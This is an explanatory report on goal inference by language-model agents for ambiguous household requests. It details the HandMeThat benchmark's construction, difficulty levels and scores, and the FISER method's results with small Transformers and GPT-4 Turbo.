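# Inferring intent before acting on ambiguous household requests to language-model agents

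## What an ambiguous household request leaves out

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions as well as write text. In a home, such an agent might control a robot that fetches, carries and cleans on request. People seldom spell out everything they want. They say "bring me a cup" in a kitchen with nine cups and expect the listener to know which one. A request is underspecified when its words fit more than one object, place or action in the scene. One remedy is goal inference, in which the agent uses what the person says and does to estimate what they want before it acts. Several research groups have tested whether this works better than following the request literally or letting the model go straight from its inputs to actions. The results depend largely on what the request left out.

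### The book on the sofa

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the example of a person tidying a room. She has put several books into a box and now asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Suppose the sofa holds a book, a coat and a cushion. She could mean any of the three, but most people would hand her the book.

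The agent receives a description of the room, a record of what the user has done so far, and her request. It does not receive her intentions, which Wan and colleagues divide into layers. Her goal is the overall result she wants, such as a tidy room. Her subgoal is the part of that goal she wants help with now, in this case having all the books in the box. The assigned task is the specific action she is asking the robot to take, which is to hand over one particular book.

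Wan and colleagues write the goal as a set of conditions, each true or false of the room at any moment. The subgoal is a condition in this set that the room does not yet meet, here that all the books are in one box. The assigned task is a much smaller condition, human-holding(book#0), which means that the human is holding one specific book. An assigned task only has to be a useful step towards the subgoal, so the robot has finished once the human is holding the book, even though the book is not yet in the box.

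The person starts with a goal, picks a subgoal, chooses a task for the agent, and puts that task into a sentence. The agent has to work backward from that sentence. Her past actions suggest she wants a book, but there may be books all over the room. She mentions the sofa, but there is also a coat on it. The agent needs both clues to identify the book on the sofa. It also has to assume that someone who is tidying puts similar things together and will keep doing so. If she had just finished with the books and felt cold, the agent would follow the same reasoning and bring her the wrong thing.

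### What can fill each gap

The sofa request leaves out which object the person means. Requests can also leave out where a thing should go, how many things the person wants, what state they should be in, or which of several acceptable options the person would like best. Where an agent can find the answer depends on what is missing.

The scene can supply details that a household request leaves out, so whether a request is underspecified depends on the room as much as on the words. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *AmbiK*, a dataset of 1,000 kitchen tasks each worded both ambiguously and unambiguously, that "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous in a room with several cups but clear in a room with one. General knowledge can also fill in missing details. A robot heating chicken wings may use any microwave-safe plate, and nobody needs to tell it to use the toaster for toast. Li, Feng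 and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *TaskGround*. A grandmother mentions that rain is coming into her office and asks a robot to get her cup and the small table ready there. She doesn't mention closing the window, washing the dirty cup, or wiping the table before the cup goes on it. The agent has to infer these target states and their order from the house and ordinary household routine.

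To fill other gaps, an agent has to look at what the person is doing. Min, Puig and colleagues (2024) note in *Situated Instruction Following* that "Can you bring me a cup?" probably means a dirty cup if the speaker is pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink, and a clean one if the speaker is standing at the bathroom sink. A person's actions can also indicate how many items they want. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024) have a person lay three plates on a table and then ask, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The sensible response is to bring three of each. An agent that hadn't seen the person lay the table could still count the plates, so evidence from the scene and from the person's behaviour sometimes overlaps.

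A trial in *PARAssist* (2026) has three scenarios, which each end with a video of a user who enters the laundry area, opens the washer, presses its buttons and says "help me with the laundry". The earlier videos show the user's other activities, which differ between scenarios. The final scene and the request give an agent no reason to behave differently across the three, so any difference in the right kind of help has to come from the user's history.

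Some missing details can come only from the user. In *SG-CoT* (2026), a user asks a robot to move the red block away. There is only one red block, but "away" could be anywhere, and the user turns out to want it in the green bowl. Preferences are also details of this kind. If somebody asks for coffee in "a mug" and the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one, Ivanova and colleagues hold that the robot should always ask, whereas it should ask only sparingly about common sense and safety. Preference cases make up 42% of their pairs. Inferring the user's goal cannot settle such preferences. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a person packing a picnic needs one more piece of fruit, and the refrigerator holds several kinds. Any of them would complete the goal, so an agent that has inferred the goal correctly may still bring a banana to somebody who wanted an apple.

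The number of gaps in this last group depends on how long the agent has been in the household. Ivanova and colleagues judge every request without any history, to keep their comparisons fair. Their dataset therefore counts "Put the cup on the kitchen table" as ambiguous whenever there are several cups, though they concede that nobody would be puzzled by it straight after "Bring me the ceramic cup". In *OntoPlan*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the example of a request to take "the book I was reading yesterday" to "my room". Their agent works from the current state of the house, which does not show who read what or whose room is whose. An agent that had been watching the day before might not need to ask.

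Requests can also omit when to act. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), a study of smart-home reminders, participants sometimes said only "turn off the stove", with no time or condition. Other requests can't be fixed by filling in missing details. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) includes an instruction to pick up a red mug where there is none, and one to open a window that is already open. Neither instruction fits the scene, so the right response is to say so. An agent with a strong habit of guessing what people meant could easily fetch a different mug.

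### How often people leave things out

Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024) ran a small study of household requests before building the system they describe in *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*. Ten people who did not know the research question watched a video of a single walk through a cluttered house. The researchers then showed them pictures of eight objects and asked them to tell a robot, from memory, to fetch each one, which produced 80 requests.

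| What the request said about the object's place | Requests |
|---|---|
| Correct room and location | 29 |
| Ambiguous, such as "on a shelf" in a house with shelves in several rooms | 22 |
| Wrong | 16 |
| Nothing | 13 |

Of the 80 requests, 51 (64%) gave no location or a wrong or ambiguous one. The speakers had seen a stranger's house once and could not have memorised where everything was. Dogan and colleagues chose this set-up to imitate somebody who has forgotten where they left a mug, but people presumably do better with their own shelves. The 64% also combines two problems. In 35 requests (44%) the location was missing or vague, which makes them underspecified. In the other 16 (20%) the speaker was mistaken, and an agent that trusted the words would go to the wrong place with no sign of the mistake. The person cannot be relied on to fill the gap in these 16 requests, because they did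 not know the location either.

Dogan and colleagues also listed the features people used to describe the objects. Common ones included colour, material, nearby objects and how full a container was. Cleanliness, which distinguishes the two cups in the example from Min and colleagues, was not among them. This is weak evidence because the study covered only eight objects in one house, but it suggests that people may not think to mention the property an agent needs.

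A larger question is whether people say less as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed participants demonstrations of physical tasks and had them write the instruction they would give another person. They break each task into K moves, and each move into an action, an object and a destination, which makes 3K components. A component scores 0 if the instruction omits it, 1 if the instruction mentions it but the listener must work out its value from context, and 2 if the instruction states it outright. Two ratios follow:

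- coverage = (components scoring 1 or 2) / 3K
- groundedness = (components scoring 2) / 3K

One minus coverage is then the share the speaker omitted, and coverage minus groundedness is the share the speaker only pointed to. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" involves two moves, each with an action, an object and a destination, for six components in total. It includes both actions and both objects but neither destination, so its coverage is four sixths. "Could you pass that from the sofa?" states the action but only points to the object ("that") and the destination (the speaker), so on a natural scoring its coverage is complete and its groundedness is one third.

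That result shows a limit of the measure for this report, because it treats "the bin on the left", which anyone can resolve by looking, the same as a "that" which makes sense only to somebody who saw the books go into the box. Still, Xu and Wu found a useful trend. As tasks grew, people relied more on context and described several moves in one phrase. The robot-control models in the study did fairly well with wording that pointed at things in the scene, but their performance dropped far more when they had to work out the action itself or the separate moves.

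### Why people leave things out

Wan and colleagues give two reasons why speakers leave details out. The speaker assumes that the listener already knows roughly what she is doing, and she balances accuracy against the effort of saying more. Both ideas come from the study of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and keep it true, relevant and clear. The psychologist Herbert Clark described speakers as relying on common ground, the history and surroundings they believe they share with the listener.

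If speakers choose their words this way, a listener can work out what they mean from what they said and what they could have said instead. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. Wan and colleagues illustrate it with another version of the sofa example. Books lie all over the room, the only coat is on the sofa, and either a book or the coat would serve the person's goal. She says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If she had wanted the coat, she could have asked for it without saying where it was. The phrase "from the sofa" is needed only if she wants a book, because it tells the listener which one. A listener can also learn from what a request omits. Ivanova and colleagues note that a person who asks for a salad does not say to wash the vegetables, and that someone who prefers them unwashed is expected to say so.

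All of this assumes that the speaker knows the facts and chooses her words with the listener in mind. In Dogan and colleagues' study, 16 requests sent the robot to the wrong place, which shows that this assumption can fail. An agent that reads meaning into every word will also read meaning into the speaker's memory errors.

### Three ways to respond

Most of these experiments take place in simulated houses. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022), a benchmark that automatically generates underspecified requests, simulates its house entirely in text. The program prints what is in the rooms, what the person has done and what she asks for. The agent replies with a command, such as one to open a cabinet, and the program prints what changed. The agent can take up to 40 actions. In a simulated 3D house, such as the one Min and colleagues use, separate software turns camera images into a map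 that the language model can read, and carries out the moves the model picks.

Researchers have compared three ways for an agent to handle the request, apart from asking the person a question.

A *literal reading* is based on the words and the visible scene, without considering the person's goal or past actions. For the sofa request, an agent using this reading would pick any object on the sofa that fits the wording.

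A *direct policy* receives everything, including the record of the books going into the box, and outputs actions without first stating a goal. It may well hand over the book, but its design doesn't require it to work out what the person wants before it acts, and nobody can see afterwards how it interpreted the request.

An *infer-first method* estimates the goal, subgoal or assigned task in a separate step before choosing actions. It might infer "she wants book#0", and can then plan from this exact instruction instead of the vague request.

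If an infer-first method beats a literal reading, the person's goal and past actions held useful information, but the improvement may come from that information rather than from the separate inference step. A direct policy has the same information but skips that step, so a win over it is evidence for the step itself. Differences in training can still confound this comparison. The infer-first models that Wan and colleagues trained also learned from the correct intermediate answers, such as which object the person wanted, while their direct policy learned only from the correct actions.

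A direct policy is not always harder to beat than a literal reading of the instruction. Tan and colleagues tested several methods on 30 problems in a puzzle game with keys and locked doors, where a player gives a partner an ambiguous instruction. They gave GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, the rules, the instruction and a picture of the game. They measured precision, the share of a method's chosen ways of helping that were right. GPT-4V scored 0.39, compared with 0.58 for a literal reading that picked at random among the objects matching the words and 0.65 for one that picked whichever match took the least effort. The problem set was small, and GPT-4V was not a pure direct policy, since it also had to say which goals seemed likely. But a method that had beaten only GPT-4V in this game might still have done worse than a partner that ignored the player's goal.

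## HandMeThat: a test built from unclear requests

To compare a literal reading with a method that infers intent, researchers need a large supply of unclear requests with known right answers. Wan and colleagues point out that everyday dialogue in real households is hard to collect together with the physical state of the room, and that it is hard to score an agent automatically when success depends on human judgement. They wrote a program to generate the requests for HandMeThat, their text-only household benchmark. The program simulates a person with a goal, computes what help she needs, and writes a request that may leave something out. Because the program sets the goal, it can check whether the agent did the right thing.

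A score on HandMeThat is only as meaningful as this procedure, which runs in several steps.

### Building an episode

An episode is one request in one house. The house has 14 fixed locations, such as a sofa, a table, a refrigerator and a sink. The program creates up to three objects of each kind and puts them in places from a fixed list. Fruit, for example, starts on the table or countertop, in the refrigerator, or in a pan. The average scene holds 230 objects of 110 kinds. Objects also have properties. A box is large or small and red, green or blue, and a shirt may be dusty. Some placement rules are odd, such as the one that always puts floor tiles and plywood in the pool at the start.

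The person's goal comes from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of 100 household activities written for robotics research. After removing duplicates and activities that did not fit their simulator, Wan and colleagues had 69 goal templates with blanks. The template for bottling fruit requires every fruit of one kind to be sliced and inside one container, so if the program fills the blanks with "apple" and "jar", the person wants all the apples sliced and in a single jar. The templates can produce more than 300,000 goals, and the agent never sees which one the program picked.

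A planner then finds an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the simulated person starts to carry it out. Plans average 25 actions. The program stops her at a random point, after 15 actions on average, and she asks for help. In the apple example, she has put one sliced apple in the jar, taken a second apple from the refrigerator and put it on the table. She now needs the knife, which is in the sink.

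In the fully observable setting, the agent starts with a description of every object in the house, along with the human's past actions and request. In the partially observable setting, it sees only the objects at its current location, so it has to walk around and open cabinets to find anything else.

### Choosing what to ask for

The program now selects the help she wants. She may want an object brought to her, moved elsewhere, or changed, for instance by being cleaned. She has a description of the object in mind, such as "the knife in the sink". Wan and colleagues call the help she wants a subgoal in the HandMeThat paper, and it corresponds to the assigned task in the sofa example.

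Each candidate task, m, gets a usefulness score, U(m), and a probability, P(m):

- U(m) = V(s) − the average of V(s after g), taken over every g in A(m)
- P(m) ∝ exp[β₁ × U(m) − β₂ × c(m)]

Here s is the state of the house when she stops, and V(s) is the number of actions she still needs to reach her goal by the best route. A(m) is the set of specific outcomes that satisfy the description, and g is one of them. For "something in the sink", A(m) includes her holding the knife and her holding a bowl. U(m) is the number of actions the agent saves her, on average, if it picks at random from A(m). The complexity c(m) is the number of details in the description. The constants β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 1.5 set the weights of usefulness and brevity. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program computes the exponential for every candidate and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to one.

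Wan and colleagues work out the scores for the apple example:

| What she might want brought | Actions saved, U | Details, c | Score, 3U − 1.5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The knife in the sink | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Something in the sink | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| An apple | −1 | 1 | −4.5 |
| The bowl in the sink | −1 | 2 | −6 |

The knife saves her three actions, while the bowl adds one, presumably because she would have to put it down again. "Something in the sink" could bring her either, so it saves one action on average. The knife scores 6 and "something in the sink" scores 1.5, which makes the knife about 90 times as likely. In practice she nearly always wants something that helps with her goal, so an agent that knows the goal can ignore most of the house.

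### Choosing the words

She may not say everything she has in mind. For the knife in the sink, the program considers the full description, "the knife", "the one in the sink" and plain "that". It chooses between them with the Rational Speech Acts model, a mathematical version of pragmatic reasoning in which a speaker and a listener reason about each other in rounds:

- L₀(m | u) ∝ l(u, m) × P(m)
- Sₖ(u | m) ∝ exp[α × (log Lₖ₋₁(m | u) − α′ × c(u))]
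- Lₖ(m | u) ∝ Sₖ(u | m) × P(m)

Here u is the words she says and m is what she means by them. L₀ is a literal listener, which assigns each meaning a probability based only on whether the words fit, so l(u, m) is 1 if they fit and 0 if they do not. P(m) is the prior, or how likely each meaning was before she spoke, and HandMeThat takes it from the formula for choosing a task.

Sₖ is the speaker in round k. She prefers words that would lead the previous round's listener to the right meaning, which the logarithm in the formula measures, and she prefers to say less. c(u) counts the details she mentions, and α′ = 1 sets the penalty for each. α = 2 sets how reliably she picks the best wording. Lₖ is a listener who infers from the words which meaning would have led this speaker to choose them. HandMeThat's program runs ten rounds, then draws the request at random according to the speaker's probabilities.

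As an example of one round, suppose a book and a coat lie on the sofa and a second book lies on the table. All three would help the speaker, so each has a prior of 1/3. She can say "that", mention the object's type or place, or mention both. To the literal listener, "that" gives each object a probability of 1/3, "from the sofa" gives the coat and the first book 1/2 each, and "coat" gives the coat a probability of 1.

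With α = 2 and α′ = 1, the speaker's weight for each wording simplifies to the literal listener's probability squared, times e^(−2c).

| What she says | Details | Weight if she wants the book on the sofa | Weight if she wants the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| "book" or "coat" | 1 | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| "from the sofa" | 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Type and place | 2 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
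| Total | | 0.197 | 0.299 |

"From the sofa" has the same weight in both columns, but the coat column has a larger total because "coat" alone would have identified the coat. Dividing by the totals gives a 17% chance that she says "from the sofa" when she wants the book on the sofa and an 11% chance when she wants the coat. From these, the listener infers that she means the book with probability 0.60 and the coat with probability 0.40.

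After one round, the phrase favours the book only mildly, but after ten rounds the book's share rises to about 0.89. Even a bare "that" favours the sofa book after one round, by 0.43 to 0.28 for each of the other objects, because the sofa book is the only object that no single detail can identify.

The result also depends on the penalty assigned to each word. The example uses a penalty of one per detail, as Wan and colleagues do in the apple example. In the data, a place, a size or a colour has a penalty of one, but naming an exact kind of object, such as "apple", has a penalty of three. If "book" and "coat" each have a penalty of three and nothing else changes, the first round gives the book 0.503 and the coat 0.497. "Coat" is no longer a low-penalty alternative, so the listener learns almost nothing from its absence. Wan and colleagues chose the constants to produce a good mixture of long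 and short requests, and did not fit them to recordings of how people talk.

### The four levels of difficulty

HandMeThat sorts episodes by what an agent needs to know to resolve the request, and it defines these categories by comparing four sets of outcomes. A(m) contains the outcomes that would satisfy the speaker's intended meaning m, A(u) those that fit her words u, A(G) those that are useful for her goal G, and A(r) those that fit r, the most probable meaning according to a pragmatic listener who knows her goal.

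| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(m) = A(u): the words cover exactly what she has in mind | She wants the knife in the sink and asks for "the knife in the sink" |
| 2 | A(m) = A(u) ∩ A(G): only what she has in mind both fits the words and helps her goal | She is slicing fruit and asks for "that one on the table", where there is a knife, a dry rag and a cooked burger |
| 3 | A(m) = A(r): several useful things fit, and pragmatic reasoning picks the right one | She asks for "that from the sofa" and wants the book, though the coat would also help |
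| 4 | A(m) ⊂ A(r): the best reading still covers more than she has in mind | She is packing a picnic and wants an apple, but her words fit any fruit |

An episode that meets the Level 1 condition also meets the Level 2 condition, so each episode has to go in the lowest level it fits.

In the worked example, a speaker who wants the coat still says "from the sofa" 11% of the time. The most probable meaning is then the book, which is wrong, and the episode fits none of the four definitions. If the program discards such episodes, as the definitions imply, the pragmatic reading is correct in every Level 3 episode by construction. An agent could therefore do well at Level 3 and still bring the wrong thing to someone who chose an unusual phrase.

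### Why there are two versions

The first version has 10,000 episodes, with 2,500 at each level. It includes 4,700 requests to bring something, 4,765 to move something and 535 to change an object's state. Wan and colleagues split the episodes into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

HandMeThat's creators later found two faults in it. The training set had only about 120 episodes per goal template, too few for a model to learn from. Some episodes were also impossible to solve, even for people. Suppose a person is packing a picnic and has so far handled only fruit. An agent could correctly work out that she still needs a drink but have no way to tell whether she wants milk or juice.

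For version 2, Wan and colleagues kept only "bring me" requests and 25 goal templates that involve only moving objects, with no cleaning, slicing or heating. They also changed the rule for where the program interrupts the person, so that her earlier actions indicate which part of the goal she wants help with. Each episode is now labeled with that part of the goal.

Version 2 has 116,146 episodes, nearly twelve times as many as version 1 and roughly 40 times as many per goal template. Most are at Level 2:

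| Level | All episodes | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,008 | 181 |
| 2 | 78,488 | 3,968 |
| 3 | 28,343 | 1,422 |
| 4 | 5,307 | 256 |

An average over the whole version 2 test set would therefore mostly measure performance on Level 2. The project website by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum still describes only the 10,000-episode version. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### How people and programs scored

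The original experiments compared people with several simple programs. None of the programs was a large language model.

The *heuristic* is a hand-written rule. It lists the objects that fit the request and uses its single guess on one of the same kind as those the person has been handling. It gets a lot of help, including the true state of every object, the request already translated into logic, and a planner that carries out the fetching.

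*Seq2Seq* is a small neural network that reads the text and writes the next command. It is a direct policy trained to imitate an expert planner's demonstrations.

Success rates in the fully observable setting were as follows:

| Version | Who acted | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 92% | 80% | 36% | 16% |
| 1 | Heuristic | 94.9% | 28.1% | 12.0% | 17.8% |
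| 1 | Seq2Seq | 22.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | People | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | Heuristic | 100% | 64.0% | 39.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | Seq2Seq | 30.4% | 28.8% | 12.8% | 14.8% |

A random agent and a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, both almost never succeeded. Each step has 15 to 30 valid commands, and the agent is rewarded only when the whole task is complete, so the learning agent hardly ever received a reward. Its success rate was still zero when it got extra reward for following the expert's first few steps.

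The human scores are imprecise. In version 1, people played 25 episodes per level in each setting, so the 36% at Level 3 is nine successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 55%. Wan and colleagues give no sample size for version 2, but every human rate there is a multiple of ten, which is consistent with as few as ten episodes per level. The programs' scores are based on more data. Their version 1 scores come from 1,000 test episodes, around 250 per level, and their version 2 percentages are consistent with 181 episodes at Level 1 and 250 at each of the other levels.

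In version 1, people's success at Level 2 fell from 80% to 52% in the partially observable setting, where they saw less of the house. In version 2, their success rates were the same in both settings, but in the partially observable one they needed about eight actions instead of four or five, because they had to look for things.

A model could do well on version 2 by learning a rule close to "bring more of the same", without working out what the person is trying to do. The heuristic follows such a rule and does not represent her goal, yet its Level 2 score rose from 28.1% in version 1 to 64.0% in version 2, and at Levels 3 and 4 it scored within a point of people. The new interruption rule probably explains much of this, since it makes the person's past actions a better guide to what she wants next.

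An agent can also raise its score by handing over one object after another until it finds the right one. Fetching an object usually takes four or five actions, the limit is 40, and the program checks for success after each action. For this reason, Wan and colleagues allowed only one attempt in their later work on FISER, a method that names the wanted object before acting. People in the original tests also had to choose a single object. Seq2Seq could keep trying, but its successes took about four actions, so nearly all of them were first attempts.

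### Telling the model what the person wants

Wan and colleagues also tested how much it helps a model to know the right answer. They trained versions of Seq2Seq that received the person's true goal, or her true subgoal, written as a logical formula. This removes the difficulty of inferring intent and leaves everything else in place. For version 2 the success rates were:

| Setting | Extra information | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
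|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observable | None | 30.4% | 31.2% | 16.4% | 12.0% |
| Partially observable | True goal | 29.8% | 31.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Partially observable | True subgoal | 29.8% | 40.0% | 28.0% | 28.4% |
| Fully observable | None | 30.4% | 28.8% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Fully observable | True goal | 26.0% | 34.8% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Fully observable | True subgoal | 69.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% | 31.6% |

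The partially observable results look much as one would expect if agents were failing partly because they could not infer intent. Giving them the true subgoal made no difference at Level 1, where the request is already clear. It raised success from 31.2% to 40.0% at Level 2 and from 16.4% to 28.0% at Level 3, which is 22 and 29 more successes in 250 episodes per level. The Level 2 gain is only about twice its standard error, so it is much less certain than the Level 3 gain.

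Giving the model the true goal helped less than giving it the true subgoal, and hardly helped at Level 2. A goal such as packing a picnic has several parts, and the model still has to work out which part the person is on. In version 1, the true goal lowered the partially observable Level 2 score from 10.4% to 8.2%, though Wan and colleagues write that performance improved at every level except the first.

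Seq2Seq failed in most of the partially observable episodes even when it was given the true subgoal. To succeed, an agent has to settle on the right object, with probability p, and then find it and hand it over, with probability q, so its success rate is roughly p × q. Giving it the subgoal can bring p close to 1 but doesn't raise q. Seq2Seq succeeded in only three out of ten Level 1 episodes, where the request is unambiguous, so its q must have been low.

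Seq2Seq's training may explain this. The expert planner that produced its demonstrations knew where everything was and walked straight to the right object, so the model never saw an example of searching. Knowing that the person wants a book is of limited use if the model doesn't know where the books are. In the partially observable setting, people took seven or eight actions when they succeeded and Seq2Seq took four, which suggests that it succeeded mainly when it happened to go straight to the right place.

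The fully observable results are harder to interpret. Giving the network the true subgoal raised success at Level 1 from 30.4% to 69.1%, but these requests were already clear, so the gain cannot have come from resolving ambiguity. Most likely, a short logical formula was easier for the network to use than an English sentence alongside a description of more than 200 objects. Some of the jump at Level 2, from 28.8% to 67.2%, probably has the same cause, so not all of it should be credited to knowing her intent.

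It is also unclear which kind of subgoal the model was given. In the HandMeThat paper, "subgoal" usually means the help she has in mind, such as the knife in the sink. In version 2, it is also the name of the new label for the part of the goal she is working on, such as having all the books in a box. A model given that label would still have to choose which book to bring. This might be why success with the true subgoal was still only about 30% at Levels 3 and 4 in full view, though those levels may also contain harder goals.

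The test measures how much one weak model gains from being given the correct answer. An agent in a real house has to work out the answer itself, and when it sometimes gets it wrong, it will fetch the wrong object however well it plans.

### What the simulated person cannot do

HandMeThat's requests come from templates such as "Bring me" or "Hand me" followed by a description, with "please" or "can you" sometimes added at random. The whole text world uses a vocabulary of 250 words. A model that learns these patterns learns only a narrow range of the ways people ask for things. The requests include no unfinished sentences, reasons, or indirect hints, such as saying "I'm cold" to get someone to bring a coat.

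The person's intent is unusually easy to infer. The planner gives her an efficient route to one goal, and she keeps to that goal until the program interrupts her. She does not put the books down to answer the phone, do two chores at once, or change her mind. Her past actions are therefore always evidence of what she still wants, and an agent loses nothing by relying heavily on them. She is also never wrong about where things are, unlike some of the speakers in Dogan and colleagues' study.

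A more technical flaw in the speaker model is that it chooses her words for a listener who already knows her goal, because the prior P(m) uses the true one. She can then say "that" and assume that anybody who knows she is bottling apples will think of the knife. The agent doesn't know her goal and has to infer it from a list of actions, which may fit several goals. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some Level 3 episodes unsolvable. In principle the model should use the range of goals that a listener could infer from what she has done and said, but they judged that this would take too much computation with so many possible goals. Tan and colleagues' method, which infers the goal from movements and words together, attempts this for a puzzle game with a much smaller space of goals.

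Wan and colleagues do not count the unsolvable episodes in either version, so a success rate of 50% at Level 3, for example, could be close to the best possible score or far below it. Level 4 is unsolvable by design, except with luck or a good guess about people's habits. The benchmark has an optional feature that lets the agent ask questions such as "Which type do you mean?", and the simulated person answers from what she has in mind or replies that either is fine. Wan and colleagues left this feature out of the scored tests because none of their models could ask questions, and they switched it off for people too, to keep the comparison fair. The people who scored 16% and 30% at Level 4 therefore had to guess.

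## FISER: naming the wanted object before acting

In the HandMeThat tests, a weak model did better when researchers gave it the person's true subgoal. A household robot would have to infer that subgoal itself, and Wan and colleagues designed FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning, AAAI 2025) to do so. A model using FISER first names the object the person wants, then chooses the actions to fetch it.

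They compared FISER with direct policies, which receive the same information but skip the naming step. Unless noted, the results below come from version 2 of HandMeThat in the fully observable setting, with one attempt per episode.

### The steps

Let s be the state of the house when the person stops, h the record of her actions, and u the words of her request. The basic method has two functions:

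- Recognise the task: TR(s, h, u) → g
- Plan: GP(s, h, g) → actions

Here g is the assigned task, such as handing her one particular book. Once the model has g, it uses g in place of the words of the request, so the planner receives "human holding book#0" and not "that from the sofa".

An optional extra step names the subgoal, p, such as having all the books in one box:

- Recognise the plan: PR(s, h, u) → p
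- Recognise the task: TR(s, p, u) → g
- Plan: GP(s, p, g) → actions

In this longer version, p replaces the record of her actions. Wan and colleagues chose to predict the subgoal because working out a person's whole plan is usually intractable. A correct p gives the later steps a short summary of what she is doing, but if p is wrong, those steps no longer have the record that could have corrected the mistake.

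### The small trained model

Large language models use a kind of neural network called a Transformer. Wan and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch, with about 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because existing small language models could not take in inputs as long as HandMeThat's.

For each object in the house, the model receives a vector, or list of numbers, that combines the object's type, properties and location. The same vector replaces the object's name in the record of the person's actions, so the model can link the book she picked up with the book in the scene. The model also receives her request and a log of its own actions and their effects.

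The network has nine layers. Each layer processes the four inputs separately and then passes information between them. After the sixth layer the model predicts one specific object, and the last three layers choose the next move. Another version also predicts the subgoal after the third layer, using four slots such as "for all, book, inside, box". The subgoal specifies only the kind of object involved, so the model still has to identify book#0 afterwards.

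To choose a move, the model scores combinations of an action and one or two objects, and takes the highest-scoring one that is possible at that moment. Wan and colleagues assume the model always has the list of possible moves, so it can never try to take milk out of a closed refrigerator.

The FISER models were trained in two ways. In *end-to-end* training, a single network of 5.1 million parameters learns to choose moves and is also penalised for naming the wrong object along the way. *Staged* training uses two networks. One, with 3.0 million parameters, learns to name the object. The other, with 1.7 million, learns to carry out a correctly named task, but at test time it relies on the first network's guess. The direct policy is the end-to-end network trained without the penalty for naming the wrong object.

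All the versions learned from about 104,000 episodes built on the same 25 goal templates as the test episodes. Wan and colleagues trained each version three times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

### Four prompts for GPT-4 Turbo

They also tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI, without any training. They wrote four prompts, each building on the one before, and three of them contain the same worked example.

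In this example, the person takes document 0 out of the cabinet, goes to the sofa, opens box 0 and puts the document inside. Then she says, "Please give me the dusty one." The scene description includes 34 dusty movable objects, among them a sock, two pans and a Christmas tree. Her actions suggest she wants one of the two documents still outside the box, both on the sofa. Only document 2 is dusty, so it is the only candidate that fits both her words and her actions.

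| Prompt | What it adds | How it uses the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The scene, her past actions, her request, a list of action types and a format for the answer | Leaves it out |
| Engineered | A list of 25 possible goals and a reminder to open closed containers | Gives the correct moves: go to the sofa, pick up document 2, return and hand it over |
| Object named | An instruction to think step by step, and the question "Which object do you think the human is asking for?" | Adds reasoning: she has been handling documents, she wants a dusty one, so she probably means document 2 |
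| Goal also named | An earlier question about what the person is doing | Begins the reasoning by matching her actions to goal 0, boxing books up for storage |

The list of goals helps a lot. Only one of the 25 involves putting paper products into a box, so anyone who has the list and sees her put a document in a box can tell what her goal is. Real households don't supply such a list. The last prompt also differs slightly from the trained model's extra step, because GPT-4 Turbo has to pick her overall goal from the list, whereas the Transformer predicts only her current subgoal.

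### Success rates

At Level 1 the request is already clear, at Level 2 the agent needs the person's goal, at Level 3 it also needs pragmatic reasoning, and at Level 4 it has to guess. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain | 72.0 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, engineered | 82.0 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 32.3 | 23.1 |
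| GPT-4 Turbo, object named | 80.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, goal also named | 77.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 37.0 | 30.6 |
| Transformer, direct policy | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 51.9 | 50.6 |
| Transformer, object named | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Transformer, subgoal also named | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 67.6 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first four. In the weighted mean, each level's weight is its number of episodes in the version 2 test set.

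Wan and colleagues' headline result of 64.5% is a plain mean, so the 181 clear requests count as much as the 3,968 at Level 2. Weighting by episodes raises the score to 67.8%. They also report that FISER improves on the best GPT-4 Turbo prompt by 70%, which is the relative gain between the two plain means (37.8% and 64.5%). The absolute gain is about 27 percentage points.

Wan and colleagues do not state how many episodes GPT-4 Turbo played for these scores. A reasonable guess is 100 per level, because their analysis of its Level 2 failures covers 100 episodes and all its scores are whole percentages. The Transformer scores also suggest 100 episodes per level in each of the three training runs, because they all end in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of three whole percentages would. With 100 episodes, a score near 50% has a standard error of five points. The published error margins are mostly one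 or two points, but they reflect only how much the three training runs differed.

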